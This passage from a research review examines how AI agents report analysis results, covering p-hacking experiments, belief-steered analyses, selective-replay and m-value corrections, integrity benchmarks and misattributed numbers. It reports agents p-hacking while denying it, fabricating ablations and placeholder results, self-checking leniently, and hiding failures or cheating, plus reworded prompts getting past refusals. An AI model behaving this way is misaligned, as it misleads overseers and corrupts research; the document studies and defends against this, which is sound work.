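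An agent can also choose which analyses to include in the multiverse after seeing their results. For example, it could drop the test set on which the new method did worst and present the remaining 36 of the 48 results as the full range. Fixing the list of analyses before seeing any results, a form of preregistration, would prevent this, but the list could still be badly chosen.

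## Do AI agents report the results that look best?

In experiments published in 2026, the behavior of AI agents varied, and much of the variation depended on their instructions. Some agents refused to manufacture a significant result, some reported significant results from data with no effects, and some abandoned attractive claims after their own tests contradicted them. The experiments measured the p-values, estimates and conclusions that agents reported, not their figures, but if an agent selects a result and then plots it, the plot is selective too.

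### Agents that refuse, up to a point

The most direct test is to ask an agent to p-hack. *Do Claude Code and Codex P-hack?*, a 2026 working paper by Asher, Malzahn and colleagues, tested Claude Code (running Claude Opus 4.6) and Codex (running GPT-5.2) in 640 sessions based on four published papers that had reported null results. The researchers varied the instructions, and when they explicitly asked for significant results, both agents refused and called the request misconduct.

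Daley, Gorbachev and colleagues (2026), in *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale*, cite the working paper as evidence that a reworded request can get past the refusals. Miao and colleagues similarly describe two earlier studies in which explicit prompting could push agents into inflating their estimates, while ordinary instructions, or ones that merely leaned toward a particular result, shifted the estimates only modestly. So an overseer who gives neutral instructions may face little risk of inflated estimates from these models on this kind of task, but the refusals offer little protection when the person instructing the agent is determined to get a particular answer.

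An agent can also misinterpret its own estimates. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) separate an agent's choice of analysis from the conclusion it draws. They had Claude Code and Codex each test twenty times whether higher immigration reduces public support for social policy. Their subtitle describes the agents as "methodologically diverse, empirically consistent, interpretively vulnerable", meaning that the agents used different methods and got similar estimates, but were prone to error when drawing conclusions from them.

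Because of that weakness, two agents could draw nearly the same plot but give it opposite headlines. This is easier to catch than most kinds of selection, because a reader who ignores the headline and looks at the estimates has a good chance of noticing the mismatch.

### Significant findings in data with no effects

Gunsilius and colleagues found the highest rates of selection, even though they did not ask the agents for anything improper. They simulated a randomized trial of an employment program with 2,000 participants at four sites. The data included nine outcomes, including earnings, debt and psychological distress, each measured 6 and 12 months after the program. They designed the simulation so that the program had no effect on any outcome.

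The researchers told each agent to explore the data freely and give a team one compelling, defensible finding to motivate its next study. The agent had to use a standard regression, but it could choose the outcome, the follow-up date, which participants to include and the exact form of the regression.

An analysis fixed in advance would have given a significant result 5% of the time. The four agents reported a significant result between 54% and 98% of the time. The rate was 54% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 88% for GPT-6.1-Sol.

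Claude's 54% is roughly what an agent would get by testing every outcome once at each date and reporting the best result. Nine outcomes at two dates make 18 tests, and if the tests were independent, at least one would be significant by chance about 60% of the time. The outcomes in the simulation were probably correlated, which would lower that rate. To reach 98%, an agent would presumably have to search further, for example among subgroups such as parents or participants at a single site.

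The prompt invited selection, so the rates do not describe agents' work in general. But overseers could easily make the same kind of request without thinking of it as an invitation to p-hack. Looking through data for a promising lead is a normal way to plan a study, and the next study would show whether the lead was real. The mistake is to report the lead with an ordinary p-value, as if the agent had planned that analysis from the start.

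Some of the agents corrected for multiple tests to account for their own searching. Gunsilius and colleagues found that this did not solve the problem, because the agents had used the data to decide which tests to count. Suppose an agent looks at 18 independent outcomes, sets aside the 12 that look flat, and applies a Bonferroni correction for the remaining six. Its threshold is 0.05/6, or about 0.008, when it should be 0.05/18, or about 0.003. The chance of a false positive is then about 14% instead of 5%, so a caption that says "corrected for multiple comparisons" would be true but misleading.

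### Replaying an agent to measure its selection

Nobody can make a human analyst forget a dataset and start again, but an agent can be restarted as often as the budget allows. Gunsilius and colleagues use this to estimate how strongly an agent's choice of analysis depended on the result, and to correct the p-value accordingly. The procedure, which they call selective replay, has four steps:

1. The agent analyzes the full dataset and reports its chosen analysis, the p-value and the code.
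2. A program draws random subsamples, each containing perhaps a tenth of the data, and runs the agent's code on every one. It separates the favorable subsamples, on which the p-value is at least as small as the reported one, from the rest.
3. Fresh copies of the agent receive the original prompt and one subsample each. Nothing in their files reveals that they are replays.
4. Each copy states the statistical model it used and the null hypothesis it tested. It then reads the original agent's description and decides whether the two analyses match.

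Let p be the reported p-value, a₁ the share of replays on favorable subsamples that chose the same analysis, and a₀ the share on the other subsamples. The corrected p-value is

p × a₁ / (p × a₁ + (1 − p) × a₀).

For example, suppose the agent reports p = 0.03 and, when replayed, chooses the same analysis on 60% of the favorable subsamples but only 20% of the others. Imagine 10,000 datasets with no real effect. About 300 would look at least as favorable as the original, and the agent would report this analysis on 180 of them. It would also report it on 1,940 of the other 9,700. So the agent would report this analysis on 2,120 datasets, and 180 of those (8.5%) would look at least as favorable as the original. The corrected p-value is therefore 0.085, which is no longer significant at the 0.05 level.

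The correction multiplied the p-value by about 2.8, a number Gunsilius and colleagues call the selection multiplier. The multiplier equals 1, leaving the p-value unchanged, if the agent chooses the analysis equally often however the results look. It can fall below 1 if the agent tends to choose the analysis when its results look weak.

In simulations, the correction reduced the false positive rate to nearly 5%. The researchers also applied the method to data from two published papers, one on the minimum wage and one on immigration and support for welfare.

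| Data | Agent's model | Selection multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum wage | GPT-6.1-Sol | Nearly 2 |
| Minimum wage | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | No sign of selection, since it kept choosing the same analysis |
| Immigration and welfare | GPT-6-Luna | 2.42 |

In the minimum-wage test, Claude Sonnet 5.5 did not favor the results that looked best, even though the researchers asked for the most statistically compelling result. In the immigration test, GPT-6-Luna explicitly tried to limit its own search but still favored the results that looked best. Gunsilius and colleagues also saw agents strongly favor such results while claiming that they had not. An agent's statement that it avoided p-hacking is therefore poor evidence that it actually avoided it.

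### What a replay assumes and costs

Selective replay is valid only if its assumptions hold, and some are demanding. The data must consist of independent units, such as people or whole schools, so the present version does not work for time series or maps. The user must also have written the prompt without looking at the data and given no feedback while the agent worked. If a researcher sees a dull result and asks the agent to try again, the replays will not reproduce that decision.

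The agent must also be reasonably likely to choose the same analysis again. With a prompt as loose as "find me something interesting", the replays may use so many different analyses that hardly any match the original.

A less obvious assumption is that the agent favors good-looking results about as strongly on a small subsample as on the full data. An effect that the agent would notice among 2,000 participants may be undetectable among 200. More replays would not solve this problem, because they would only give a more precise estimate of how the agent behaves on small samples.

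Finally, Gunsilius and colleagues assume that the code is correct and that the agent describes it accurately, an assumption they label "Trust your agent". The correction therefore addresses selective reporting but not fabrication or misattribution. An overseer who doubts that a plotted number came from the data has to settle that before a replay is worth running.

Replaying the agent takes most of the time, while sorting the subsamples takes almost none. In some experiments, the agent took up to 157,000 times as long to choose an analysis as the code took to run. In one set of tests, which used real data with no real treatment effect, the researchers planned 240 replays for each of 102 analyses and ended up with 24,542 sessions. If each replay cost $1.68, which is what Miao and colleagues paid per analysis with a different agent, correcting one p-value would cost about $400.

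That could be worth spending before an expensive trial, but hardly anyone would spend it on every figure in a report. The method also works better for agents that analyze an existing dataset than for agents that train neural networks to produce their own data, because each replay might have to include the training.

An alternative that takes less computation is to let the agent explore only half of the data, then have a program run the chosen analysis once on the hidden half. The p-value from the hidden half is valid however much the agent searched in the first, provided the analysis is sound. Gunsilius and colleagues object that splitting the data limits the agent's flexibility. It also leaves less data for the final test. For many overseers, splitting the data will still be better than running hundreds of replays.

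### Opposite conclusions from the same data

An agent may also favor a result because it fits a belief. Miao and colleagues gave agents opposing beliefs about four questions on which human researchers disagree. One was whether immigration affects support for the welfare state, and the others concerned coffee and health, social media and teenagers' mental health, and gut bacteria and body weight. Each agent's instructions contained a short paragraph stating its belief and a request to analyze the data rigorously. Nobody told the agents to p-hack or to reach a particular result.

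The agents were copies of Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each agent fitted ten statistical models per round for ten rounds, saw the results as it went, and then chose one of the 100 models to report. The experiment used 20 agents for each belief and produced 160 reports.

On all four questions, agents tended to report results that supported their assigned beliefs. In the immigration data, agents with pro-immigration beliefs tended to report that immigration raises support for welfare, and those with anti-immigration beliefs that it lowers support. The two groups' average estimates of the effect of a one-percentage-point increase in a country's share of immigrants differed by 2.0 percentage points. Among 42 human teams that had analyzed the same data and stated their views on immigration, the gap was 2.8 points.

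The researchers then scrambled the data so that immigration had no real connection with attitudes to welfare. The gap shrank to 0.8 points. Since the data no longer contained a real effect, the remaining gap must have come from the agents' choices.

Because the system logged every model, the researchers could see how the gap arose. After the first round, agents with opposite beliefs had nearly identical results. Their results then diverged as the agents decided what to try next, and the gap widened further when they chose what to report. For instance, analyses that counted the immigrants already living in a country tended to give negative results, while analyses that counted new arrivals tended to give positive ones. The pro-immigration agents were more likely to count new arrivals.

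Two of the logged explanations come from agents that had each run a simple regression and found a small negative effect. The anti-immigration agent treated it as evidence that immigration reduces support for welfare. The pro-immigration agent said that differences between countries might be distorting the result and decided to adjust for them. That is a good reason to continue the analysis, and the other agent could have given it too. An agent that questions only the results that go against its position can end up with a biased answer even if every decision is defensible.

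On the questions about social media and gut bacteria, half of these agents had instructions to be skeptical, and they reported smaller effects than the believers did. For the skeptical agents, a weak effect was the best-looking result, so the agents were not simply selecting for large effects.

### Why reviewers passed most of the reports

An AI reviewer based on GPT-5.4 found no major methodological error in 137 of the 160 reports, or 86%. People with PhD-level training in statistics or a related field reviewed 40 of the analyses, with three reviewers for each, and did not know that an AI agent had produced them. At least two of the three reviewers passed 78% of these analyses. The reviewers did not agree especially well, and individual reviewers passed 69% on average.

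Opposing beliefs did not significantly change the AI reviewer's pass rate. Miao and colleagues also excluded reports that failed review from their comparisons, so errors the reviewer could detect do not explain the gap.

The reviewers saw a summary of each analysis, about as detailed as a published paper, but not the other 99 models. A pass therefore means that the chosen model was reasonable, not that its result was typical of what the agent had found. An overseer who reads a polished report with one figure is in much the same position.

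Each analysis took about 15 minutes and cost about $1.68. Someone with a conclusion in mind could commission 20 analyses for about $34 and publish the one that best supports it, which would have a good chance of passing review. Human analysts could do the same, but the time it takes has always limited them.

Four months later, Gunsilius and colleagues wrote that the latest models appear to resist this kind of steering by assigned beliefs. If so, users who reveal their opinions to an agent are less likely to sway its results, but the paper also shows that these models can still select for significance.

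### The m-value

Miao and colleagues propose a way to show where a reported result falls among the alternatives. They define the m-value (m for multiverse) as the probability that another reasonable analysis of the same data would give a result at least as extreme. To calculate it, they take the share of analyses with results at or below the reported one and the share at or above it, and double the smaller of the two. If 66 of 4,392 analyses gave a result at or below the reported one, the m-value would be 2 × 66/4,392, or 0.03.

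A p-value is based on how a result might vary if the same analysis were run on new data, whereas an m-value is based on how it might vary if the same data were analyzed differently. A finding can easily look strong by one measure and weak by the other. In the immigration data, one human team had reported an effect more than twelve standard errors from zero, which gives a tiny p-value, but its m-value was 0.03 because few other analyses gave a result as extreme.

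The alternatives come from a procedure called Agentic Bootstrap. Agents with opposing and neutral beliefs analyze the data many times, and the system logs every model they fit, including the ones they would not have reported. For the immigration question, the agents fitted more than 6,000 models, of which 4,392 passed the AI review. The set cost about $100 to produce, and anyone can reuse it to judge other claims about the same question and data.

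The middle 95% of the agents' analyses had Z-scores from −5.3 to 2.9, where a Z-score is the number of standard errors between an estimate and zero. Researchers often treat a Z-score beyond about 2 in either direction as significant, so analyses that passed review could support a highly significant negative effect or a significant positive one. A reader would learn much more from a plot of all 4,392 estimates with the reported one marked than from the reported one alone.

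Miao and colleagues then calculated m-values for 897 analyses by the human teams. If people had drawn their analyses at random from the same set, 5% would have had an m-value below 0.05. The actual figure was 13.5%, and 40% among the statistically significant human results. Significant results are bound to be more extreme than average, so the 40% should be compared with the figure for the agents' own significant results, which was 16.7%.

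Miao and colleagues take the difference as a sign of substantial selective reporting by people. That is plausible, but about a fifth of the human analyses used methods that the agents did not try. Some human results may look extreme because a specialist knew one of those methods.

The main weakness of the m-value is that it depends on the set of alternatives. Gunsilius and colleagues note that adding agents with extreme anti-immigration beliefs would make strongly negative results look more ordinary, even though neither the data nor the reported analysis had changed. But when Miao and colleagues changed the model and rebuilt the set with Codex, 93% of the judgments about which human results were extreme stayed the same.

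A low m-value also doesn't show that a result is wrong. If most of the alternatives fail to adjust for something important, the one good analysis may be the outlier. A wrong result can have a high m-value if most of the analyses make the same mistake. An overseer can learn from the m-value that a conclusion depends heavily on the choice of analysis, but somebody still has to judge which analysis is right.

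### P-hacking advice at Meta

The evidence so far comes from experiments designed to reveal selective reporting. Daley and colleagues report on an agent that Meta gave its staff to help with A/B tests, in which a company shows two versions of a product to randomly chosen users and compares the results.

Meta took unusual care to keep the numbers accurate. The agent decides which procedures to run, but ordinary fixed code calculates every number the agent reports. The system rejects a formal report unless each table and figure links to the output of one of these procedures. This should make it very hard for the agent to put an invented number in a chart.

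Daley and colleagues report that an AI agent recommended p-hacking techniques in "a number of sessions", such as removing the readings from unfavorable days. Some users had asked for help finding or justifying a significant result. Daley and colleagues do not say how many sessions were affected, so their report shows that the problem occurs in real work but not how common it is.

If an A/B test runs for 14 days and the two versions are equally good, dropping the new version's two worst days will raise its average measured advantage by about 0.9 standard errors. The remaining numbers would all be genuine, and each could have a perfect record of where it came from.

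Daley and colleagues attribute the advice to sycophancy, the tendency of language models to tell users what they want to hear. They add that agents make extra comparisons almost effortless, whereas limited time used to restrict how many an analyst could make. Meta now audits completed sessions for searches across metrics or time periods, exclusions made after seeing the results, and decisions to extend a test already running. Staff may still search freely when looking for a bug, but they are supposed to base a product launch on metrics, success criteria and a duration fixed in advance. Daley and colleagues do not report how well the audits work.

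### Agents that gave up their best claims

The main contrary evidence comes from Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished machine-learning papers, with six days and $3,000 of model access for each. The agents had to write a paper good enough for a leading conference, which gave them a reason to make their results look impressive.

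Before the experiment, 7 of the 11 collaborators who answered predicted that the agents would p-hack or cherry-pick. The researchers read the raw logs and all the agents' saved code, and found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to support a better story. Both agents started with more marketable claims, but dropped them and reported negative results.

One agent planned to show that a personality trait trained into a language model would spread to behavior outside the training, but it dropped this claim after an early test found nothing. Later it gave a rival method the same training budget as its own, and the comparison overturned the paper's new main claim. Most of the fluid-dynamics papers that McGreivy and Hakim reviewed lacked this kind of fair test against a strong baseline. The other agent got a result that seemed to reverse its negative finding, checked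 the statistics and found an error.

The main agent in each run could delegate work to subagents. In five cases, a subagent invented or misrepresented a result, and each time the main agent caught the problem before it reached the final draft. The researchers had told the main agent to double-check the subagents' work. An instruction to check can therefore be effective, but these cases don't show that an agent would check without one.

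When the researchers repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol, the agent registered its hypotheses in advance and reported a negative finding. The study had only three main runs on two questions, but the researchers examined them much more closely than was possible for any single session in the large experiments.

The agents still selected results to some degree. David Africa, an author of one of the original papers, reviewed the agent's version and wrote that its results "seem clearly a result of post hoc choices". Both agents also received several AI reviews of their drafts, and their final reports gave too much weight to the most lenient one.

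Negative results can also be convenient. The agents had to produce a paper and could not just report that they had failed. Their experiments were often too small to detect a real effect, which makes a negative result easy to get. One agent tried a few ways of building a detector, failed, and argued that no such detector could exist. Some collaborators thought settling for a negative result so early was similar to gaming the task. Kirgis and colleagues disagreed, because they counted only deception in support of a marketable but false claim as gaming.

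The study says little about figures. One of the two papers had none in its main text, compared with 15 in the human version.

### Why the findings differ

The studies disagree partly because the researchers measured different things. Kirgis and colleagues looked for deception, while Gunsilius and colleagues measured whether an agent's choice of analysis depended on the result. An agent that chose an analysis because the result looked good could still describe its work truthfully, so it could pass the first test and fail the second.

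The strongest evidence is for the effect of prompts, because two teams changed the instructions and kept the rest of the task the same. Agents refused a blunt request to p-hack but could accept a reworded one, and a one-paragraph belief in the prompt was enough to make two groups of agents report different results from the same data. The agents that reported significant effects in data with no real effects were told to find something compelling. The agents that gave up their best claims had to answer a set question, and AI reviewers kept rejecting their drafts. Nobody has yet tested the same agents in both situations, so it is hard to say how much of the difference comes from the prompt.

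The choice of model also matters. With the same prompt and the same kind of data, GPT-6.1-Sol reported significant results far more often than Claude Opus 5.5. This comparison comes from one task, and the models change every few months, so it is too little to conclude that one company's agents are more honest.

Whether an agent reports the best-looking result probably also depends on the task. An agent with a fixed dataset can improve a disappointing result only by analyzing the data differently, while one that can run new experiments may find that a lucky result disappears when it tries again. Whoever sets the task can also largely remove the reward for luck by averaging many runs. In *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*, a LessWrong post about agents competing to train an image classifier quickly, the final scores come from running each solution 200 times. If single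 runs had a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, the average of 200 would have a standard error of only 0.07 points, so an agent would gain almost nothing by submitting code that had done well once.

Many of the competing agents' improvements were small enough for this to matter. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 gained most of their speed by shortening training from 10.5 passes through the data to between 9 and 9.75. A single lucky run could easily make a schedule that is slightly too short look long enough.

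An overseer can apply the same idea when requesting a figure. "Show me the most interesting result" invites an agent to search, while a request to plot the accuracy of both methods on a named test set, with every run shown, leaves it much less to choose. Fixing only the quantity of interest is not enough. When Miao and colleagues told all their agents in advance which quantity to estimate, a similar gap remained between those with opposing beliefs, because the agents could still choose how to estimate it.

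## How often do agents' papers report results their files do not support?

Besides picking the best-looking of their real results, agents can report numbers that nothing in their files supports, or describe experiments they never ran. In the largest test so far, published in October 2026, Lee, Kim and colleagues (*Into the Unknown*) gave nine agents the same 15 open research problems, and 114 of the 135 resulting papers failed an integrity check that looked for roughly these faults.

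Nearly all the problems came from current or former scientists at US national laboratories. Each scientist suggested an unpublished follow-up to one of their own papers that an agent could carry out entirely by computer. The fields included plasma physics and quantum computing. The agents received the original paper with its code and data, had no time limit, and could revise their work up to five times. They had to hand in a paper, the code and the run logs. Their instructions included the integrity rules, one of which was that the paper's numbers must trace back to the logs.

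### One failed item fails the paper

An LLM judge, a language model that assesses another system's work, graded each paper four times. Each time, it read the paper, searched the files and answered a list of questions about integrity. A paper passed a question only if it did so in at least three of the four gradings, and it passed overall only if it passed every question.

In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) re-analyzed the judgments and counted 2,376 items, or nearly 18 per paper. Only a fifth of the items failed. But because a paper must pass every item, many papers are likely to fail even if the agent is fairly careful. If an agent had a 98% chance of passing each of 18 independent items, about 30% of its papers would still fail.

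| Agent | Papers that passed every item (of 15) | Papers that passed at least 90% of items (of 15) | Share of items passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Astra | 11 | 13 | 98% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 6 | 9 | 89% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 9 | 90% |
| Six others, including Claude Opus 5, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 | 0 each | 0 each | 54% to 67% |

Even if papers had needed to pass only 90% of the items, which would let a paper with 18 items fail one, 104 of the 135 would still have failed. Whether a paper passed depended far more on the agent than on the threshold.

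The judge flagged 90 papers because the text did not match the code, 85 because reported numbers contradicted the recorded evidence, and 68 because they claimed work that the agent had not done. A paper could have several of these faults. The agent typed results into its code and presented them as computed in only two papers. None of GPT-6-Astra's 15 papers had numbers that contradicted the evidence.

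Lee and colleagues describe the 114 papers as not honest, a stronger claim than the evidence supports. In one example from Alfaqeeh and colleagues, a paper reports 400 passes through the training data, but the logs show 320. In another, the paper reports ten random seeds, but the agent ran nine. An agent that changed its plan without updating the text would produce the same mismatch as one that deliberately reported a false figure.

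Some agents checked their work badly. Claude Fable 5 planned to test four variants of a method at two settings, but wrote a program that ran them at only one. It based its completion check on that program's list of runs, not the plan, so the check showed 41 of 41 runs finished when four planned runs were missing. Lee and colleagues read the records of 64 submissions and found some form of overly lenient self-checking in 58.

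All these verdicts depend on the judge, GPT-6-Astra, which is also the model that came out best. To test the grading, Lee and colleagues asked the scientists to assess some of the papers without knowing which agent wrote them. The judge's verdicts matched all 41 of the scientists' comments on whether the papers had met their research goals. This is good evidence for that part of the grading but little evidence for the integrity verdicts, because the scientists were not asked to compare the papers' numbers with the logs.

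### Real numbers from the wrong run

When a paper's numbers are judged to contradict the evidence, the agent may have invented a number or copied a real one from the wrong place. Alfaqeeh and colleagues tried to distinguish these cases by hand, searching the agent's files for the source of each of 256 numbers from 18 of the submissions. Forty-five were settings or extraction errors, which left 211 reported results.

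| Label | Reported results |
|---|---|
| Traceable to the right source | 158 |
| In the files, but from a different experiment, metric or run | 47 |
| No source found | 6 |

Of the 53 unsupported numbers, 47 were misattributed. The sample deliberately included extra numbers that an automated checker had approved, and correcting for this gives a misattributed share of 81%.

The correction also affects the estimate of how common unsupported numbers are. Dividing 53 by 211 gives 25%, but that is the rate in the sample, not in the papers. The study's published accuracy figures imply that the right source did not support about a quarter of the results in the first batch of papers and about a third in the second. These are rough estimates from a small number of papers.

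The misattributed numbers included a standard deviation reported as an average error, a baseline's score credited to the new method, and a single seed's result presented as the average of three. One paper gave 1.57 as the overhead of a quantum circuit, but the matching number in the files was a time in seconds.

The six numbers with no source may not be fabricated, since some came from earlier publications and the agent may have calculated others while writing without saving them. The labels also have limits, because both people who assigned them belonged to the research team. They initially agreed on 41 of the 48 numbers that both checked, and on 45 after one of them revised four labels that broke the written rules.

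One misattributed number can change what a figure appears to show. Suppose an agent trains an image classifier on increasing amounts of data and plots the average test accuracy. For the middle point, its plotting script accidentally reads the results of a larger network trained on the same 20,000 images.

| Training images | Accuracy of the standard network | Accuracy in the plot |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 62.1% | 62.1% |
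| 20,000 | 66.3% | 69.8% |
| 40,000 | 70.2% | 70.2% |

Although the agent ran every experiment and invented nothing, the plot shows the second doubling of the data adding only 0.4 points, so an overseer would reasonably decide to stop collecting data. In the real results, each doubling adds about 4 points, so it might be worth paying for another 40,000 images.

### Why finding the number is not enough

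Automatically searching the agent's files for a reported value is almost useless against the most common error, because a misattributed number is by definition somewhere in the files. In the example, the plot would pass because 69.8 appears in the larger network's results. Alfaqeeh and colleagues found that this test accepted 95% of the unsupported numbers in their first sample and 87% in their second.

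It would also miss many made-up values, because an agent's files can contain so many numbers that one of them often matches by chance. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues slightly altered reported values to make them wrong, 88% of the altered values still matched a number in the files.

They built a checker that also asks whether the matching number has the right label. It uses no AI model and works in four steps:

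1. It extracts results from the paper's text and tables, along with the words around them.
2. It searches the result files for values that round to the same number. It ignores large data dumps and anything written for people to read, including the paper itself.
3. It scores how well the words around the number match the words in the file's label for it.
4. It repeats the search with ten slightly different values, called decoys. It certifies the original number only if its score is at least 0.12 and higher than every decoy's.

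The score is the number of shared words divided by √(U × C), where C is the number of words kept from the paper and U is the number of distinct words in the paper's context and the file's label combined. If the decoys, which are nearby values, score just as well, the match could be a coincidence and is weak evidence that the number came from that entry.

Suppose the paper's text repeats the wrong number from the plot, and the checker keeps five words around it: standard, network, test, accuracy and 20,000. The file's label is the same except for "large" instead of "standard". The two share four of six distinct words, so the score is 4/√(6 × 5), or 0.73, far above the threshold.

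The decoys for 69.8 run from 68.8 to 70.8 in steps of 0.2, leaving out 69.8. One of them, 70.2, happens to be the standard network's real result with 40,000 images. Its label also shares four of the five words, so it ties with the reported number, and the checker does not certify 69.8. This is partly luck, because the checker would have certified the wrong number if the result with 40,000 images had been 70.3, which is not a decoy.

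Mistakes like this were uncommon on the hand-labeled results, where 78 of the 85 numbers that the checker certified were traceable (92% precision). The checker achieved this precision by certifying few results, only about 23% of those in the second sample. Most of the numbers it did not certify were also traceable. It often left them uncertified because a sentence contained several numbers or the files contained many similar results. An overseer can therefore have some confidence in a certified number, but a missing certificate is only a reason to look further.

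Given the same candidate sources as the human labelers, the language model Claude Opus 5.5 recognized 95% of the traceable numbers but also accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, compared with 7 for the checker. Of the 52 numbers that both the model and the checker accepted as traceable, 51 were.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues then ran the checker on 99 of the papers. On average, it certified 76% of the numbers in GPT-6-Astra's papers and 63% in GPT-5.6-Sol's, but 8% to 17% for each of the other agents. The researchers attribute the gap to differences in how traceable the agents' numbers are, because the checker recognized about half of the traceable numbers in the labeled sample, regardless of which agent wrote them.

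That explanation must be incomplete. If the checker recognized only half of GPT-5.6-Sol's traceable numbers, it could not have certified 63% of all the model's numbers with so few mistakes. It must have recognized a larger share in the wider set of papers, perhaps because OpenAI's agents label their files more clearly or write sentences that are easier to match. Clear labels help an overseer, but they don't make the numbers more accurate.

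### A second judge passed twice as many papers

Alfaqeeh and colleagues also had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the papers using the original questions and scoring rules. It passed 12 of them on integrity, while the official judge had passed 6. The two judges agreed on 22 papers. Of the other eight, Claude passed seven and the official judge passed one.

This is a large difference for a test whose headline result is a pass rate. We can't attribute it to the model alone, because the second judge also ran in different software and had different access to the files. Nobody has had experts settle the disagreements, so we don't know which judge is more accurate.

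The ranking held up better. Both judges found the fewest faults in papers by OpenAI's agents, more in those by Anthropic's and the most in those by agents with openly downloadable models. GPT-6-Astra's good results therefore probably don't come only from a judge favoring its own work. The second judge, also made by Anthropic, was most lenient toward Anthropic's agents, but the difference was small enough that it could be due to chance.

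### When the experiment fails

An earlier study found something closer to fabrication. *MLR-Bench* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) had Claude Code, running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, carry out experiments for ten machine-learning tasks. LLM judges concluded that in eight of the ten, the reported results came from synthetic or placeholder data instead of the experiment.

The usual cause was an experiment that would not run. When the code crashed or a software package was missing, the agent often wrote code to generate plausible results and carried on, sometimes despite explicit instructions not to fabricate results. Human reviewers caught some cases because the numbers were implausible. One noticed that a random guesser, which should score about 0.5, had scored 0.65. The judges caught more because they could read the code and logs.

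This study is now usually summarized as "80%", but it covered only ten tasks, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 44% to 97%. The researchers also chose the tasks by hand, and the model is now very old. *YouRA* (Woo, Lee and Huang, 2026) reused the ten tasks with newer Claude models and a system that scans each run for mock data and hard-coded results. In an automated check, papers from this system relied on real data more often than those from two other systems, which is encouraging, though the team was testing its own system.

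The methods that Alfaqeeh and colleagues used could miss this kind of fabrication. If a script invents an accuracy of 71% and saves it under the correct label, the number in the paper will match the saved result. Some fabricated numbers may therefore count as traceable, so the finding that most unsupported numbers are misattributed doesn't show that fabrication is rare. The official judge read the code and found hard-coded results in only two of the 135 papers, which suggests that the crudest form was rare in that benchmark. We can't tell from these studies whether the improvement since 2025 comes from better models, working code supplied at the start or generous computing time.

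Criticism can also lead an agent to invent results. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that starts from a published paper, tries to improve the paper's method and writes up the result. AI reviewers then comment on the draft, and the writing agent revises it. When a reviewer asked for more thorough ablations, the agent often added results for ablations it had not run, and the review score went up. The reviewers saw only the paper, so they could not tell that the results were invented.

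Miyai and colleagues responded by telling the writing agent not to invent data if a reviewer asked for a new experiment. It still tended to invent data unless it also received a detailed, well-organized summary of the real results. Even with both measures, two of the three papers they released described minor experiments that never took place. People who had examined the text, results and code of 18 papers chose these three as the best. For one of the three topics, the papers with higher automated review scores contained more invented numbers and claims than the chosen paper.

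The first version of The AI Scientist similarly invented ablations when its instructions required them. Both systems required experiments from an agent that could only write. A reviewer who wants another experiment should send the request to an agent that can run it, or at least accept "we did not test this" as an answer. Checking can also help. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, the main agents caught their subagents' false results.

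### Problems that agents leave out

An agent can also mislead an overseer without stating a false number, by not mentioning that something went wrong. The fullest account of this is based on one person's experience rather than a measurement. In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026), Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organization Redwood Research writes that the agents he used, mostly Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, often exaggerated what they had done, played down problems and stopped before finishing.

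In one case, an agent ran a script to set up new computers and reported that the task was done, although the script had printed errors showing that it had failed. In another, Greenblatt asked a model to combine several approaches to a problem, and it did not point out that one of them had got its high score by cheating. In both cases, the model acknowledged the problem as soon as he asked. Separate AI reviewers helped, but a confident write-up sometimes led them to overrate the work.

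Greenblatt says that his use was unusual, with long, difficult tasks that are hard to check, and that closely supervised programming probably has fewer of these problems. He also thought it about 70% likely that the problems would shrink greatly within a year. His experience still suggests an easy check for overseers, asking the agent directly what it skipped and what failed, although a truthful answer would not prove that the rest of the report was sound.

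More recent models still have a version of the problem. In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that in two of its tests, the new models failed more often than GPT-6 Astra did to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in its coding agent, Codex, substantially reduced these omissions. If the missing file held the results for one of four datasets, an agent could draw an accurate chart of the other three without mentioning the fourth.

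### None of these rates is a share of false figures

Several of the results in this section are close to 80%, but they measure different things.

| Source | What it counted | Result | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | 135 papers | 84% | The paper failed at least one integrity item |
| Lee and colleagues | 135 papers | 63% | Reported numbers contradicted the evidence |
| Alfaqeeh and colleagues | Results reported in the sampled papers | Roughly a quarter to a third | The number had no support from the right source |
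| Alfaqeeh and colleagues | Only the unsupported results | 81% | The number was in the files but belonged to something else |
| Chen and colleagues | 10 tasks | 80% | The results came from synthetic or placeholder data |

The share of papers with errors is a poor measure of how often individual numbers are wrong. The 99 papers that the checker processed had about 147 testable numbers each. If each number had an independent 1% chance of being wrong, 77% of such papers would contain at least one wrong number.

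These rates are even harder to apply to figures. The checker reads numbers from text and tables, so it can't check the height of a bar or the points on a curve unless the paper also prints their values. Lee and colleagues' failure categories don't separate figures from the rest of the paper. One of their scientists did add a question about whether the figures were readable and properly labeled, but a readable figure can still show results from the wrong run.

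The closest evidence on figures comes from Miyai and colleagues, who compared three selected papers by their system with its code and results. In two of them, the text claimed findings that were not evident from the figures. This is a fault in how the agent described its plots, and three selected papers are too few to estimate a rate. In another case, the first version of The AI Scientist invented a plot. Nobody seems to have traced the plotted points in a large sample of agents' figures back to the runs.

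Figures might be more reliable than text, because a plotting script usually reads its values from a file and so avoids the copying errors a language model makes when it retypes numbers. Miyai and colleagues found that converting results into tables automatically greatly reduced such errors. But a script that opens the wrong file can plot a whole curve incorrectly, and an overseer can't easily search the logs for a value that appears only as a point on a plot.

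## What can an overseer learn from raw data and run logs?

An overseer who has the raw data, the run log and the plotting script can trace a plotted point to its source, even if its value doesn't appear in the paper. Journal editors have long asked human scientists for similar files but often don't get them.

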